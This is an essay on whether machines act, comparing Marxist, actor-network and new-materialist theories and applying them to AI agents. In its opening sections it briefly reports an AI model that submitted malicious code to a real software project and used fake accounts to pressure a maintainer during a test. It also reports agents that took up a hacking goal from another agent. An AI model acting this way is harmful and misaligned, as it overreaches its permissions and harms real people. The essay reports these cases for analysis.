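# Do machines act? Marxist, actor-network and new-materialist accounts of AI

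## What is in dispute when people ask whether a machine acts?

Agency is the capacity to act. Social theorists have long asked whether machines have it, and three traditions have answered at length. Marxists usually hold that what looks like a machine's action is really past human labour, which the machine's owners put to work under particular social relations. Actor-network theory, which began in the sociology of science, and new materialism, a looser family of theories about matter, both hold that things act too, because they change what happens. Most of these theorists wrote about guns, power grids and the climate. AI agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps with software tools, came later and do not fit these examples well.

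Much of the disagreement is about what the verb means. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Someone who says "the model attacked the project" may mean any of five things.

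1. *The model had effects.* Something happened to the project that would not have happened without the model. This is the thinnest sense of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry notes that agency of this kind "is virtually everywhere", since any two things in a causal relation act on each other. Salt water acts on a hinge.

2. *It behaved as if it were pursuing a goal.* Its steps hang together as means to an end, and an observer who knows the end can predict many of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The attack makes sense as an attempted route to that data. Nothing follows about what goes on inside the model.

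3. *It intended the result.* Here the speaker credits the model with something like a belief and a desire that together brought the attack about. The standard account in philosophy, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson around 1960, explains action through intention, and it has a useful wrinkle: one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who switches on a light and so alerts a burglar meant to light the room and did not mean to warn anyone. The wrinkle matters for Mythos 5. In simulated reruns of the episode, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that the model frequently described its targets as simulated while attacking them, yet often answered, when they put the question separately, that an attack would harm real people.

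4. *It is to blame.* Judges want more than a harmful result before they hold someone responsible. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that they separate a planned crime from damage done by a sleepwalker, and a competent adult from one who acts under compulsion. His own checklist asks for goal-directed agency based on beliefs and desires, for real alternatives, and for control, in the sense that the agent's own beliefs and desires made the difference. Law and morality can also part ways here. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, argues that an entity's actions may have legal consequences even if it falls far short of being a moral agent. And blame is in part something that other people hand out, so it can land on a party that intended nothing.

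5. *It did productive work of its own.* The attack took code, invented identities and persuasion, all of which would cost a person time and effort. Did the model contribute that labour, or did it pass on the stored work of the people who wrote its training text, labelled its data and built its chips? The question sounds odd about an attack. It sounds less odd about a model that writes a company's software.

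Some of these claims can be true of a machine while others are false. A thermostat has effects, since it switches on the boiler and the room warms. But its response is fixed, and the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. A hotel guest can predict its behaviour well by saying that it "wants" the room at twenty degrees. That prediction fails if an electrician carelessly swaps two wires, so that the signal for heat starts the air conditioning. The room then cools, and the thermostat keeps signalling for heat until somebody notices. Nobody supposes that it intended the cold room, and the electrician gets the blame. It is less obvious whether the thermostat does any work. It spares a caretaker trips to the boiler room, which can be described as doing the caretaker's work or as making that work unnecessary.

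Unlike a thermostat, a dog that is after the roast on the kitchen table can adapt when its way is blocked. If the door is shut, it goes round by the garden. Philosophers disagree about whether it also intends to take the roast. Davidson thought that only humans have the relevant attitudes, because having them requires language. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ascribe such states to animals wherever this best explains the behaviour. Hardly anyone thinks the dog is to blame in the way a human thief would be. People scold it to train it, and its owner pays for the roast. An animal's usefulness doesn't settle whether it counts as working, either. A sheepdog brings in a flock that a farmhand would otherwise have to bring in, yet Marx counted domesticated animals among the instruments of labour.

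All five claims can be true of an employee at once, but one can also be true without another. Suppose a worker in a commercial bakery uses flour from a contaminated sack and makes customers ill. Her goal was to fill the morning's order. She intended to use that flour but not to poison anyone. She may still be to blame if she skipped a check that the bakery requires, so blame does not require intended harm. If someone had forced her at gunpoint to use flour she knew was bad, she would have used it knowingly, but most people would excuse her. Her morning's labour is productive work on Marx's account, whether or not she is to blame for the illness.

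### The three traditions

Historical materialism, which Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels developed in the 1840s, explains social life by how people produce what they live on and who controls that production. Marx wrote most directly about machines in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, and then in *Capital* (1867). In *Science, Agency, and Ontology* (2018), the political theorist Simon Choat defends Marxism against new materialist criticisms while granting that the critics have some points. Marxists accept that machines have effects, and Choat insists that matter has properties of its own, which limit and sometimes determine what people can do with it. Marxists focus on productive work and on who owns the machine and who gains from its use. Choat distinguishes an electricity line as a mere line from the same line as fixed capital, Marx's term for machinery and other lasting equipment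 that gradually passes its value to products.

Actor-network theory took shape in the early 1980s, when Michel Callon and Bruno Latour in Paris and the British sociologist John Law were studying how scientists and engineers get their results. They treat every action as the work of linked humans and things. They use the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of events. Under their rule of symmetry, researchers should describe people and things in the same terms, without deciding beforehand which of them acts. For them, acting therefore means having effects. They deliberately do not require intention, but they do not claim that a door or a gun has intentions.

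New materialism got its name in the 1990s and spread through the humanities after 2000. Its best-known proponents include the political theorist Jane Bennett, Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, and the philosophers Rosi Braidotti and Manuel DeLanda. According to Choat, they share a friendlier attitude to natural science than their predecessors had, a belief that all things have agency, and a flat ontology, the view that no kind of entity is more real or basic than another. Like Latour's school, they care most about effects, but they question intention more strongly. Bennett holds that human intentions are themselves produced by chemical, hormonal and electrical events in the body. If so, a theorist cannot use intention to separate human action from everything else, because intention arises from the same kind of matter.

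Latour often appears on lists of new materialists, and Choat's list starts with him. The grouping has some basis, since Bennett took the word "actant" from him and he defended a flat ontology of his own. But an objection to one school can easily fail to apply to the other. Actor-network theory began as a way of describing cases, and a researcher can follow its rule of symmetry without holding any view about what matter is like. New materialists do hold such views, and they draw on physics and biology for support. A critic might therefore refute the claim that metal is creative without undermining the rule of symmetry. The distinction between the schools is not sharp, however, since Latour also made large claims about what exists.

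### How developers make an AI agent

What each tradition can say about AI depends on how the systems are made. A present-day agent is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a number for its strength, called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network, which predicts what comes next. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that this involves billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computation, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also takes a good deal of human labour to collect,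 clean and label the data.

The resulting network can continue a text in almost any style, but that does not make it good at completing tasks, so the developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores reflect human raters' preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the model can practise on a great many problems without anyone reading its attempts. A good final score may reinforce all the steps that led to it, including ones the developers would have disliked if they had seen them.

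Finally, developers wrap the model in more software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools, plan ahead and affect things outside the conversation. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command based on that result. This cycle may repeat for hours.

No one in this process writes the behaviour line by line. The developers write the training program, choose the data, decide what earns a high score and write instructions in ordinary language. The rest of the behaviour comes from the weights, which no one set by hand. An engineer who wants to know why a model opened a fake account therefore has no line of code to look up. Fourie's description of Mythos 5 as "pursuing its programmed goal" is a little loose, because the testers gave it a task and the model produced the steps.

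### What AI researchers mean by agency

Engineers call such systems agents without meaning to settle any philosophical question. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of agents in software engineering, distinguishes "agentic" as a technical label from agency as philosophers discuss it, which is linked to intention and mental states. The technical label still needs a definition, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so it includes thermostats. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own definition is narrower, requiring that an AI agent be able to carry out increasingly complex and consequential goal-directed action, in several domains, with limited external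 control.

A stricter formula comes from Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. A system has what they call functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- it generates actions, on the basis of information from its environment, in the direction of some objective;
- it represents how actions relate to outcomes;
- it adapts when that relation changes, so that it keeps up or improves its performance.

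The rewired thermostat fails the last two conditions. Its designers knew how heating affects a room, but the device holds no model of this and cannot revise one. Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree. They rate a bare language model low on the second condition because it holds correlations between prompts and responses. It does better with tools, because the results of its commands show what those commands did. They also limit functional agency to autonomy about means. The system finds its own way to an objective that someone else may have supplied.

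Neither definition requires mental states like ours. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that crosses a room successfully without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. Policy documents take the same approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) breaks an agent down into perception, planning, memory and execution, all of which can be tested from the outside. Of the five senses, AI researchers have defined goal-directed behaviour but have not addressed intention, blame or productive work.

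How far that leaves them from intention depends on one's philosophy of mind. Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. On that view, the second sense differs little from the third. *Math for AI safety* (2026) finds the approach increasingly useful for AI agents, and notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Most defenders of the standard account think successful prediction is not enough. They hold that the right representations must actually exist inside the system, and a purely functional definition cannot show that they do.

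Some critics refuse to describe machines as agents at all. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) maintains that agency implies an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, and that AI systems have none in any meaningful sense. It argues that they behave deterministically, apart from randomness added by developers, and get their purposes from outside. The point about determinism is weak. In response to arguments of this type, List says that judges never ask whether a defendant could break the laws of nature, and that human beings also consist of mindless parts.

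The point about purposes is stronger, and people who define action functionally nearly concede it. But a purpose that comes from outside a machine need not come from a person. According to *Math for AI safety*, in a July 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after getting it from another AI agent, not a human. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* objects most to how such talk draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy the systems for their own purposes. Marx had a similar complaint about how economists of his day wrote about machinery.

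## Why do Marxists deny that machines act?

Marx attacked the economist Lord Lauderdale for wanting to treat machinery as a source of value independent of labour. In *The Fragment on Machines*, part of the *Grundrisse*, Marx calls this absurd and borrows the radical writer Thomas Hodgskin's reply that the builder of a road may share profits with the people who use it, but the road cannot. Hodgskin's point allows that a good road makes a great difference, since carts go faster on it. But a road is not a person, so it has no claim on the profits.

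Later Marxists who deny that machines act draw on three of Marx's arguments, about purpose, value and what he called fetishism. The arguments are independent of one another, and they do not all rule out the same kind of acting. Marx himself never set out a general case against machine agency.

### The architect and the bee

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx divides work into the worker's own activity, the material, and the instruments. An instrument is a thing that the worker puts between himself and the material to carry his activity to it, as a spade carries a digger's effort to the soil. The worker relies on the instrument's physical and chemical properties, but the activity is his because he directs it to a purpose. A bee builds cells that put many architects to shame, but even the worst architect imagines the house before he builds it. The worker likewise starts with the result in mind,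 and he has to hold himself to that purpose until the job is done. This takes close attention, and the duller the job, the more attention it takes.

Marx argues that instruments do nothing useful unless someone uses them for a purpose. Iron rusts, wood rots, and yarn that nobody weaves is wasted cotton, so living labour has to "rouse them from their death-sleep". He adds that people mostly notice a tool's origins when it fails, as when a blunt knife reminds its user of the cutler who made it.

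Marx says he is presupposing labour in an exclusively human form, and he contrasts people with spiders and bees, not with looms, so this comparison offers limited evidence about machines. In 1867 he hardly needed to argue that a loom has no picture of the finished cloth. But his argument depends on whether the builder represents the result beforehand and uses that representation to guide its work. An AI agent that drafts a plan and checks its work against the plan is therefore a particular problem for this argument.

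Marx cannot deny that machines act merely because someone else gives them their goals, or he would have to deny that most employees act too. He says that the worker realises a purpose of his own, yet a few lines earlier he says that the capitalist decides which article the worker makes. A hired spinner spins because the mill owner wants yarn to sell, but she counts as acting on a purpose of her own because she takes up the task and subordinates her will to it.

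### What a machine adds

Marx defines the value of a commodity as the labour it takes to produce it under normal conditions. A spinner adds new value to cotton by working on it for a certain time. The same work transfers to the product the value of the cotton and of whatever part of the spindle she wears out. In Marx's example, a machine worth £1,000 wears out in 1,000 days. The whole machine takes part in the work every day, but only £1 of its value goes into each day's product, and it can never transfer more value than it had. Marx therefore calls money spent on machines and materials constant capital, and money spent on wages variable capital, because only the part spent on wages grows. If a worker replaces the value of her wages in six hours and the working day lasts twelve, the employer keeps the value she adds in the other six.

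The same reasoning would apply to AI. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model, which answers 10 billion queries before the company retires it. The training run can then pass on only one cent of value to each answer, however good the answers are, and that cent represents the labour of engineers, data labellers, chip makers and miners. The electricity and the computers that run the model pass on their own value separately. A model's weights do not wear out as a spindle does, so the figure of 10 billion is a guess about how many queries the model will answer before a better one replaces it.

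Marx also allowed for that kind of loss, which he calls "moral depreciation" in his chapter on machinery. A machine in perfect order loses value once someone can build an equally good one with less labour. Suppose that after 4 billion queries other companies learn to train an equivalent model for $20 million. Each later answer then takes on only a fifth of a cent. The owner, who still had $60 million to pass on, can now pass on only $12 million and loses the other $48 million, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

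A company may charge much more than a cent. Value depends on the labour needed, but the price a buyer pays can be above or below that value. When a new machine is rare, its owner produces with less labour than his competitors but can sell at a price that reflects their slower methods. Marx says that profits are exceptional during this period because the use of the machine is "a sort of monopoly". Suppose translators charge $30 for a page and the model's owner charges $10. Nearly all of the $10 may be profit, yet the training run has still passed on one cent of value. On a Marxist account, the rest depends on what the owner can charge while rivals lack the technique, and it shrinks as they catch up.

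Although a machine adds no value in Marx's account, employers buy it because it changes what their workers' time produces. He imagines an invention that lets a spinner spin 36 pounds of cotton in six hours instead of 6 pounds. Her six hours add as much new value as before, but it is spread over six times as much yarn, so each pound becomes cheaper. If machines also cheapen the food and clothes that workers live on, workers need a smaller part of the day to cover their wages, and employers gain the rest. Marx says that, apart from wear and running costs, the machine's help in making the yarn is free, like the help of wind or water.

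Wind also adds no value in this sense, yet it moves ships. The value argument is therefore compatible with all the effects machines have, and concerns only whether they do productive work of their own, in a specialised sense of "productive". It depends on the labour theory of value, which most economists since the 1870s have rejected. And if value is defined as human labour, the conclusion that machines add none follows from the definition, however capable they become, and not from anything people have learned about them.

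Marxists who write about AI still rely on the claim that machines create no new value. In *Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence*, Kaps (2026) discusses software that directs warehouse workers, which makes their labour more intense and easier to control, and software that recommends products to shoppers, which sells goods faster. According to Kaps, neither creates new value, but both matter a great deal to the people they affect.

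### Powers that seem to belong to things

Fetishism is the mistake of taking a power that comes from social relations for a natural property of a thing. For example, Marx remarks earlier in the *Grundrisse* that with money a relation between individuals appears as "a metal, a stone". A gold coin buys bread because people in a certain kind of society accept it, and chemical analysis of the gold would not reveal that power. As Choat notes, Marx also called this mistake "crude materialism". The anthropologist Alf Hornborg has since extended the charge of fetishism to machine technology as such.

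One can apply the idea to a machine by asking which of its powers would remain if its owner and the reason for running it changed. Marx says that gold would still be useful as gold if it stopped being money, and that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital. A loom weaves cloth for a cooperative as well as for a mill owner. But nineteenth-century looms also seemed to make people work longer, even though each yard of cloth now took less labour. The longer day came from the owner's finances and the workers' need for wages, not from the loom itself. The owner wanted to recover the cost of the loom before a better one came out, and he lost money whenever it stood still. Marx quotes a cotton magnate who complained that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a mill hand who leaves the mill makes £100,000 useless.

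Employers made the same mistake about skill, to their own advantage. Marx cites their statement to factory hands that "the master's machinery" did far more in production than the hands' own labour, which anyone could learn in six months. He grants that the individual's skill counts for very little beside the science, natural forces and mass of labour in the factory. But that science and labour came from many people, whose combined power now looked like a quality of the machine and therefore of the master who owned it.

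On this account, workers who obey the pace of a machine are subject to a real power, but they fall into fetishism if they think that the machine is the source of their subjection. Kaps sees the same danger in some left-wing writing on AI, which presents AI as an almost autonomous force that controls people's minds and neglects the companies that run it for advertising revenue.

The test of changed ownership works well for clear cases like the long working day, but less well where a machine's construction and its social use are hard to separate. Choat concedes that automated machinery suited capital because of its material properties. Kaps goes further and argues that if workers took over a system built to schedule them for speed, it would still need different data, goals and constraints before it could serve them. If so, some of the original owner's power is built into the design and would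 pass to a new owner.

### The machine with a soul

In the *Fragment on Machines*, however, Marx writes as if machines do act. A worker's skill guides a hand tool, but at a machine she passes on its action to the raw material, watches over it and guards against interruptions. The machine now has the skill and strength, and is "itself the virtuoso, with a soul of its own". It consumes coal and oil as the worker consumes food. Marx even says that science makes the machine's lifeless limbs "act purposefully". Because this science is not in the worker's head but confronts her as an alien power, she is no longer much like the architect.

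Marx's language in *Capital* is no less vivid. He calls a system of machines driven by one engine a "mechanical monster" whose body fills entire factories. He writes that the craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory the machine uses the worker. In his account, the machine confronts her as dead labour, his name for past work stored in a machine, which dominates living labour and pumps it dry.

In a third passage, Marx compares two ways of trading. A farmer sells corn in order to buy clothes and stops when she has them. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He begins and ends with money, so he has no natural stopping place and can trade the £110 again. Marx calls value the "active factor" in this circuit, because value changes from money into goods and back while it grows. His German phrase is *automatisches Subjekt*, which later translators render as "automatic subject".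 For Marx, the merchant or manufacturer is the conscious representative of this movement, or capital personified.

Most Marxists think Marx did not contradict himself. On the usual reading, workers are dominated in the factory and the machine system does set their movements, but the power that dominates them is capital. It takes the form of machines on the factory floor. Capital here means a social relation in which people who own no means of production have to sell their working time to people who do, and competition forces the owners to seek profit or go under.

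The best evidence for this reading is Marx's treatment of Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system. Ure described the automatic factory both as workers of many kinds tending a system of machines with skill and as a vast automaton with mechanical and human organs, all subordinate to a force that regulates itself. Marx points out that the workers are the subject of the first description and the automaton is the subject of the second. He says that the first fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capital. For Marx, then, whether the machine is in charge depends on the social arrangement around it.

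Marx qualifies his other phrases similarly. He calls the machine a virtuoso with a soul, but locates that soul in the mechanical laws that work through it. The automaton has intelligence and will, but "in the person of the capitalist". A few pages after the virtuoso passage, Marx observes that nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs, and calls machines organs of the human brain made by the human hand. He says they show how far social knowledge, or the "general intellect", has become a force of production. Pasquinelli's *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019) says that this English phrase echoes British campaigns for popular education in the 1820s.

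The reconciliation is convincing about the working day and about who gives the orders, but it does not account for everything. Marx says that machinery, with few exceptions, works only if people labour in common, and that the instrument makes this a technical necessity. A cooperative would face the same requirement. Critics may also ask why a social relation counts as an "active factor" when a steam engine does not. Marx partly answers this through his tone, mocking value's "occult quality" of adding to itself and joking that it lays golden eggs. Later in the book he traces the eggs to unpaid labour. Capital acts only through people, who do what it requires because they would otherwise lose their firms or their wages.

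The *Fragment* conflicts more seriously with the argument about value. In it, Marx predicts that as production comes to depend on science more than on hours worked, labour time will cease to be the measure of wealth. If so, the value argument would no longer hold in a largely automated economy. Spence (2019), in *Marx against Marx*, compares the *Fragment* with *Capital* and reads it as one moment in Marx's self-education. This seems fair about labour time, because *Capital* keeps labour as the source of value throughout. But it does not explain away the image of the machine with a soul, which reappears in *Capital* as the monster.

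### AI as a copy of the division of labour

Marx's remark that machines are organs of the human brain leaves open how human work gets into them. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has given the fullest recent answer. Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, a prize lecture on automation and AI, sorts theories of automation into four groups:

- *Standpoint theories* begin with social conflict. Employers bring in machines where workers resist, and Marx thought that one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 as weapons against revolts.
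- *Labour theories* explain a machine's design by the way people had already divided up the work.
- *Metric theories* begin with measurement. Employers need to measure work before they can price or mechanise it, and their methods of measuring suggest new machines.
- *Value theories* look at which inventions capital adopts. Marx mentions an American stone-breaking machine that the English did not use, because the "wretch" who broke stones by hand cost so little.

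Pasquinelli thinks a good theory needs all four, but his best-known claim belongs to the labour group. Adam Smith had suggested that the division of labour gave rise to machines. Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating engines, developed this idea in 1832. In his account, managers split a job into simple steps, someone finds a tool for each step, and a machine unites the tools under one source of power. Marx agreed in the *Fragment* that machines mostly came about because the division of labour made workers' operations more and more mechanical, until a mechanism could replace the workers.

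*Capital* gives the example of envelope-making. One worker folded the paper, a second applied the gum, a third turned over the flap and a fourth embossed the emblem. A single machine then took over all these operations and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour. Calculation followed a similar course. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony used Smith's division of labour to compute logarithmic tables by hand, and Babbage tried to build the same method into his Difference Engine. Pasquinelli concludes that computing began as the automation of divided mental labour.

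Pasquinelli extends this to AI. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for tiny online tasks, played a big part in making ImageNet, an early collection of training pictures. Language models learn from records of much more varied work. Users then ask them for small pieces of work, such as an email or a description of a picture. In his view, the models both extract such tasks from people and automate them. He calls machine learning "the automation of automation" because an engineer once had to study a job and design a mechanism for it, whereas a training process finds the patterns in the finished work. On this view, the competence in an email written by a model belongs to the many people who wrote emails before.

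Even older machines did more than copy how people worked. Marx says that in the developed factory, engineers analyse the process without regard to how human hands would carry it out. The spinning jenny worked 12 to 18 spindles from the start, when, by his account, spinners who could manage even two threads at once were extremely rare. The gap between human and machine methods is wider with AI. Pre-training on human text fits Pasquinelli's account well, but reinforcement learning fits it less well, because a model can practise on problems that a computer marks and can settle on steps that no worker ever took. A Marxist can correctly reply that people chose the problems and built the marking system, but this shows only that people set the task, not that the machine copies how they do it.

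Pasquinelli stays closer to Marx on economics. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. He regards much of their income as monopoly rent, or income from controlling something that others need and cannot easily reproduce. Here, that is a concentrated store of collective knowledge. This would help explain how an answer that carries a cent of value from training can sell for far more.

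Pasquinelli also returns to Marx's formula for the rate of profit, *p = s / (c + v)*, where *s* is surplus value, *c* is constant capital and *v* is variable capital. A hypothetical firm spends $100 on equipment and materials and $100 on wages, and its workers produce $100 of surplus value, so the rate is 50 per cent. If it automates and spends $150 on equipment and materials and $50 on wages, and each dollar of wages still brings in a dollar of surplus value, the surplus falls to $50 and the rate to 25 per cent. Pasquinelli expects cycles more than a steady fall, since displaced workers find other jobs and their resistance prompts new rounds of automation. But the rate falls in this way only if machines add no value. If an AI agent could add value as an employee does, the formula would give no reason for profits to fall.

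Finally, Pasquinelli argues that automation is "never autonomous" because it always depends on living labour. His evidence is model collapse, the decline in quality that researchers have found when they train models on other models' output. He infers that companies will always need fresh human material, and he suggests that collapse already makes language models' output less consistent. But leading models have kept improving, so collapse looks like a problem that developers can manage. Even if models always need human material, they could still act, just as people act despite learning most of what they know from others.

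## What does Latour mean when he says that things act?

Bruno Latour agreed with Marxists that no machine works alone, but he thought the same was true of people. In his 2005 introduction to actor-network theory, he defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. Researchers can test whether a thing is an actor by comparing what happens with it and without it. Hitting a nail with a hammer has a different result from hitting it with a bare fist, so the hammer is an actor in that piece of carpentry, though it would not be if it had stayed in its drawer.

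This definition leaves out the mind. Edwin Sayes, a sympathetic commentator, calls it a "minimal conception of agency" and reads it as a rule of method in a paper that David Banks reviewed for The Society Pages in 2014. On his reading, researchers should ask what part a thing played in a particular event, which may be large in one case and very small in the next.

Almost anybody could accept a definition this weak, including most Marxists. Latour's theory becomes controversial when he draws conclusions from it about people.

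### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

The best-known example of symmetry is Michel Callon's 1986 study of scallop fishing in Brittany. The scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay was shrinking, and three marine biologists had seen a possible remedy in Japan. Scallop larvae there attached themselves to collectors that people hung in the sea, grew safe from predators, and later went back to the sea bed. Nobody knew whether larvae of the French species would anchor themselves too.

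The plan needed the cooperation of three groups. Fishermen had to leave the young scallops alone until they were big enough to harvest, other scientists had to accept the biologists' results, and the larvae had to anchor. Callon describes the biologists' dealings with all three in the same terms. The biologists had to interest each group in the plan, give it a role, and find a few members who could represent the rest. This meant talking to the fishermen's representatives and holding long "negotiations" with the larvae over currents, starfish and the material of the collectors. The biologists then treated the few larvae that did anchor as representatives of all the scallops in the bay.

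In later trials no larvae attached to the collectors, and one Christmas Eve the fishermen dredged up the scallops that the biologists were protecting. Callon treats these as the same kind of event, in which a few had seemed to represent many, but the many then behaved differently.

The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor had asked his colleagues to explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same sorts of causes, rather than attributing truth to nature and error to society. Callon extended this rule to nature and society themselves, treating both in the same way. A sociologist who decides beforehand that fishermen have interests and larvae have only a biology will look for the cause of the failure among the fishermen and may never consider the larvae.

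In a note, Callon warns readers not to take his phrases to mean that larvae held opinions about the plan, and says it matters little to his account whether scallops behave as they do because of their genes or a divine scheme. Still, the vocabulary he applies to both people and scallops comes from human affairs. He uses "negotiation" literally for fishermen but only by analogy for larvae. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley later objected that Callon had to rely on the biologists for what he knew about the larvae.

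### The citizen and the gun

Latour gives his most detailed argument about manufactured things in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He begins with two American slogans. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association (NRA) replies that people, not guns, kill people.

Latour calls the campaigners' position materialist, because it puts the danger in the gun and holds that a law-abiding citizen who picks one up becomes dangerous. He calls the NRA's position sociological, because it attributes everything to the person and treats the gun as a neutral carrier of human will. He finds it amusing that a conservative lobby offers the kind of explanation people more often hear from the Left.

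Latour admits that this is a caricature, since no materialist believes that guns kill by themselves. The serious materialist claim is that a person who would otherwise only have been angry may become a criminal because a gun is at hand, so what people are depends partly on what they hold. The NRA can maintain only that the gun leaves the killer's moral character unchanged, not that it adds nothing, since killing with fists or knives is slower and messier.

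Latour thinks both sides wrongly assume that the natures of the person and the gun are already fixed, and then argue about which of them did it. He instead describes the part that things play in human action, which he calls technical mediation, and gives "mediation" four meanings: interference, composition, black-boxing and delegation.

Interference concerns goals. Suppose an angry man wants to hurt someone but isn't strong enough, so he gets a gun. The man and the gun now form a third agent, and Latour asks which goal this new agent will pursue. If it pursues the man's original goal, he has used the gun as a tool and the NRA is right. If it pursues what the gun is built for, the materialists are right. But Latour thinks it more often pursues a new goal that belonged to neither. For example, the man wanted only to injure, but with a gun in his hand he now wants to kill.

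Latour calls this change of aims "translation", and his theory is known for this idea of goal translation. Translation, in his sense, creates a new link between two things and changes both of them.

Latour's gunman doesn't illustrate the idea very well, because many guns are made for killing, and a man who comes to want to kill seems to have taken over the gun's purpose. A camera is a better example. Suppose a couple buy one to help them remember their holidays, and after a few years they choose destinations by how good the photographs will be. Choosing destinations this way was neither their aim when they bought the camera nor part of a camera's function. Latour also invented his gunman, and he offers no evidence about how often holding a gun changes what people want to do, which is a question for criminologists and can't be settled by deciding what "act" means.

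For Latour, the actor is a "citizen-gun" or "gun-citizen", distinct from both the person and the gun. He insists that each changes the other. "You are a different person with the gun in your hand", he writes, and the gun is different from what it was in the armoury or the drawer. For example, a sporting gun becomes a weapon when its owner points it at someone who is screaming.

Latour prefers the word "actant" to "agent" because people rarely call a thing an agent, and because "actant" leaves open where one actor stops and another begins. The actants in his story of the shooting depend on how he describes it. He could replace the gunman with a class of unemployed loiterers, or with the man's unconscious motives. He could describe the gun as something that a lobby puts in children's hands, or as a trigger, a spring and a firing pin.

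Latour concludes from this that neither people nor guns kill, and that the various actants must share responsibility for the action. "Responsibility" can mean either causing something or being to blame for it. A faulty valve can be responsible for an explosion in the causal sense, but nobody thinks of punishing it. Latour argues for shared responsibility in that sense and passes over the question of blame. Sayes, who defends him on most points, concedes that actor-network theory makes it impossible to ask which individuals and groups should answer for what happened.

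### The chimpanzee's stick

Latour raises the objection that people and tools still seem unequal, because people make tools and not the other way round. His example is that women make computer chips but no computer has ever made a woman. He replies by looking at how people tell the story of a tool.

Latour argues that action belongs to the whole group that carries it out, including the things in it. In his example, a chimpanzee wants a banana that is out of reach. It picks up a stick, finds it too blunt, and stops to sharpen it. Sharpening the stick is now a small task within the task of getting the banana, and the more such tasks the chimpanzee adds, the more getting the banana depends on all of them together. Latour calls this composition. He writes that the chimp plus the sharp stick "reach (not reaches) the banana", using a plural verb because they act as a group.

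The same goes for larger undertakings. Flying takes airports, launch pads and ticket counters as well as planes and pilots, even though headlines read "Man flies". Latour says that the US Air Force flies, not its B-52s. Anyone may still name one member of the group as the prime mover, but an explanation of the flight has to include the others.

This is convincing about flying, but less so as an answer to the objection. The chimpanzee began because it wanted the banana, and the stick wanted nothing. Someone can agree that only an air force can fly a bomber and still want to know who ordered the raid. Latour replies that his account may end with finished human subjects and finished objects but cannot start with them, since each has already acquired abilities from the other. He points to the old idea, which he finds in Hegel, Marx and Henri Bergson, that people become what they are through the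 things they make. This explains how the chimpanzee became an animal that can plan with sticks, but it does not show that the stick now has a share in the planning.

### The broken projector

Latour uses an overhead projector to explain why people often don't notice how much things do. During a lecture nobody thinks about the projector, and nobody would mention it in describing what is going on. When it breaks down, the audience becomes aware of it as a single object. The repairers then open it and find a lens, a bulb and other parts, each with its own job, and the audience is now watching a group of people gathered around an object. The number of actors has gone from none to one to many, and some of them are human.

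Latour calls the reverse process black-boxing. At first the future parts of a machine have nothing to do with one another. Then someone who has met an obstacle enlists one of them, a shared goal takes shape, and some part becomes indispensable to all the others. Once the parts work together smoothly, people treat them as a single thing and eventually forget it is there. A breakdown can reverse these steps, and a repair can take the machine through them again, so he thinks the number of actors present is not fixed.

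Marx noticed something similar when he said that a blunt knife reminds its user of the cutler. But Marx finds a worker behind the failed tool, while Latour finds workers along with bulbs, forests and quarries, some of it millions of years old. He asks readers to look around the room they are in and consider how far back they would have to go to trace everything that lets them read in peace.

### The policeman made of concrete

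In Latour's example, a university wants drivers to slow down on campus. If it put up signs, some drivers would slow down out of concern for the students. Instead, its engineers build a speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman, and drivers slow down to protect their suspension. Latour thinks this selfish motive is much more widespread than concern for the students, "at least in France". The chancellor, who sees slower cars from her window, need not care about the motive.

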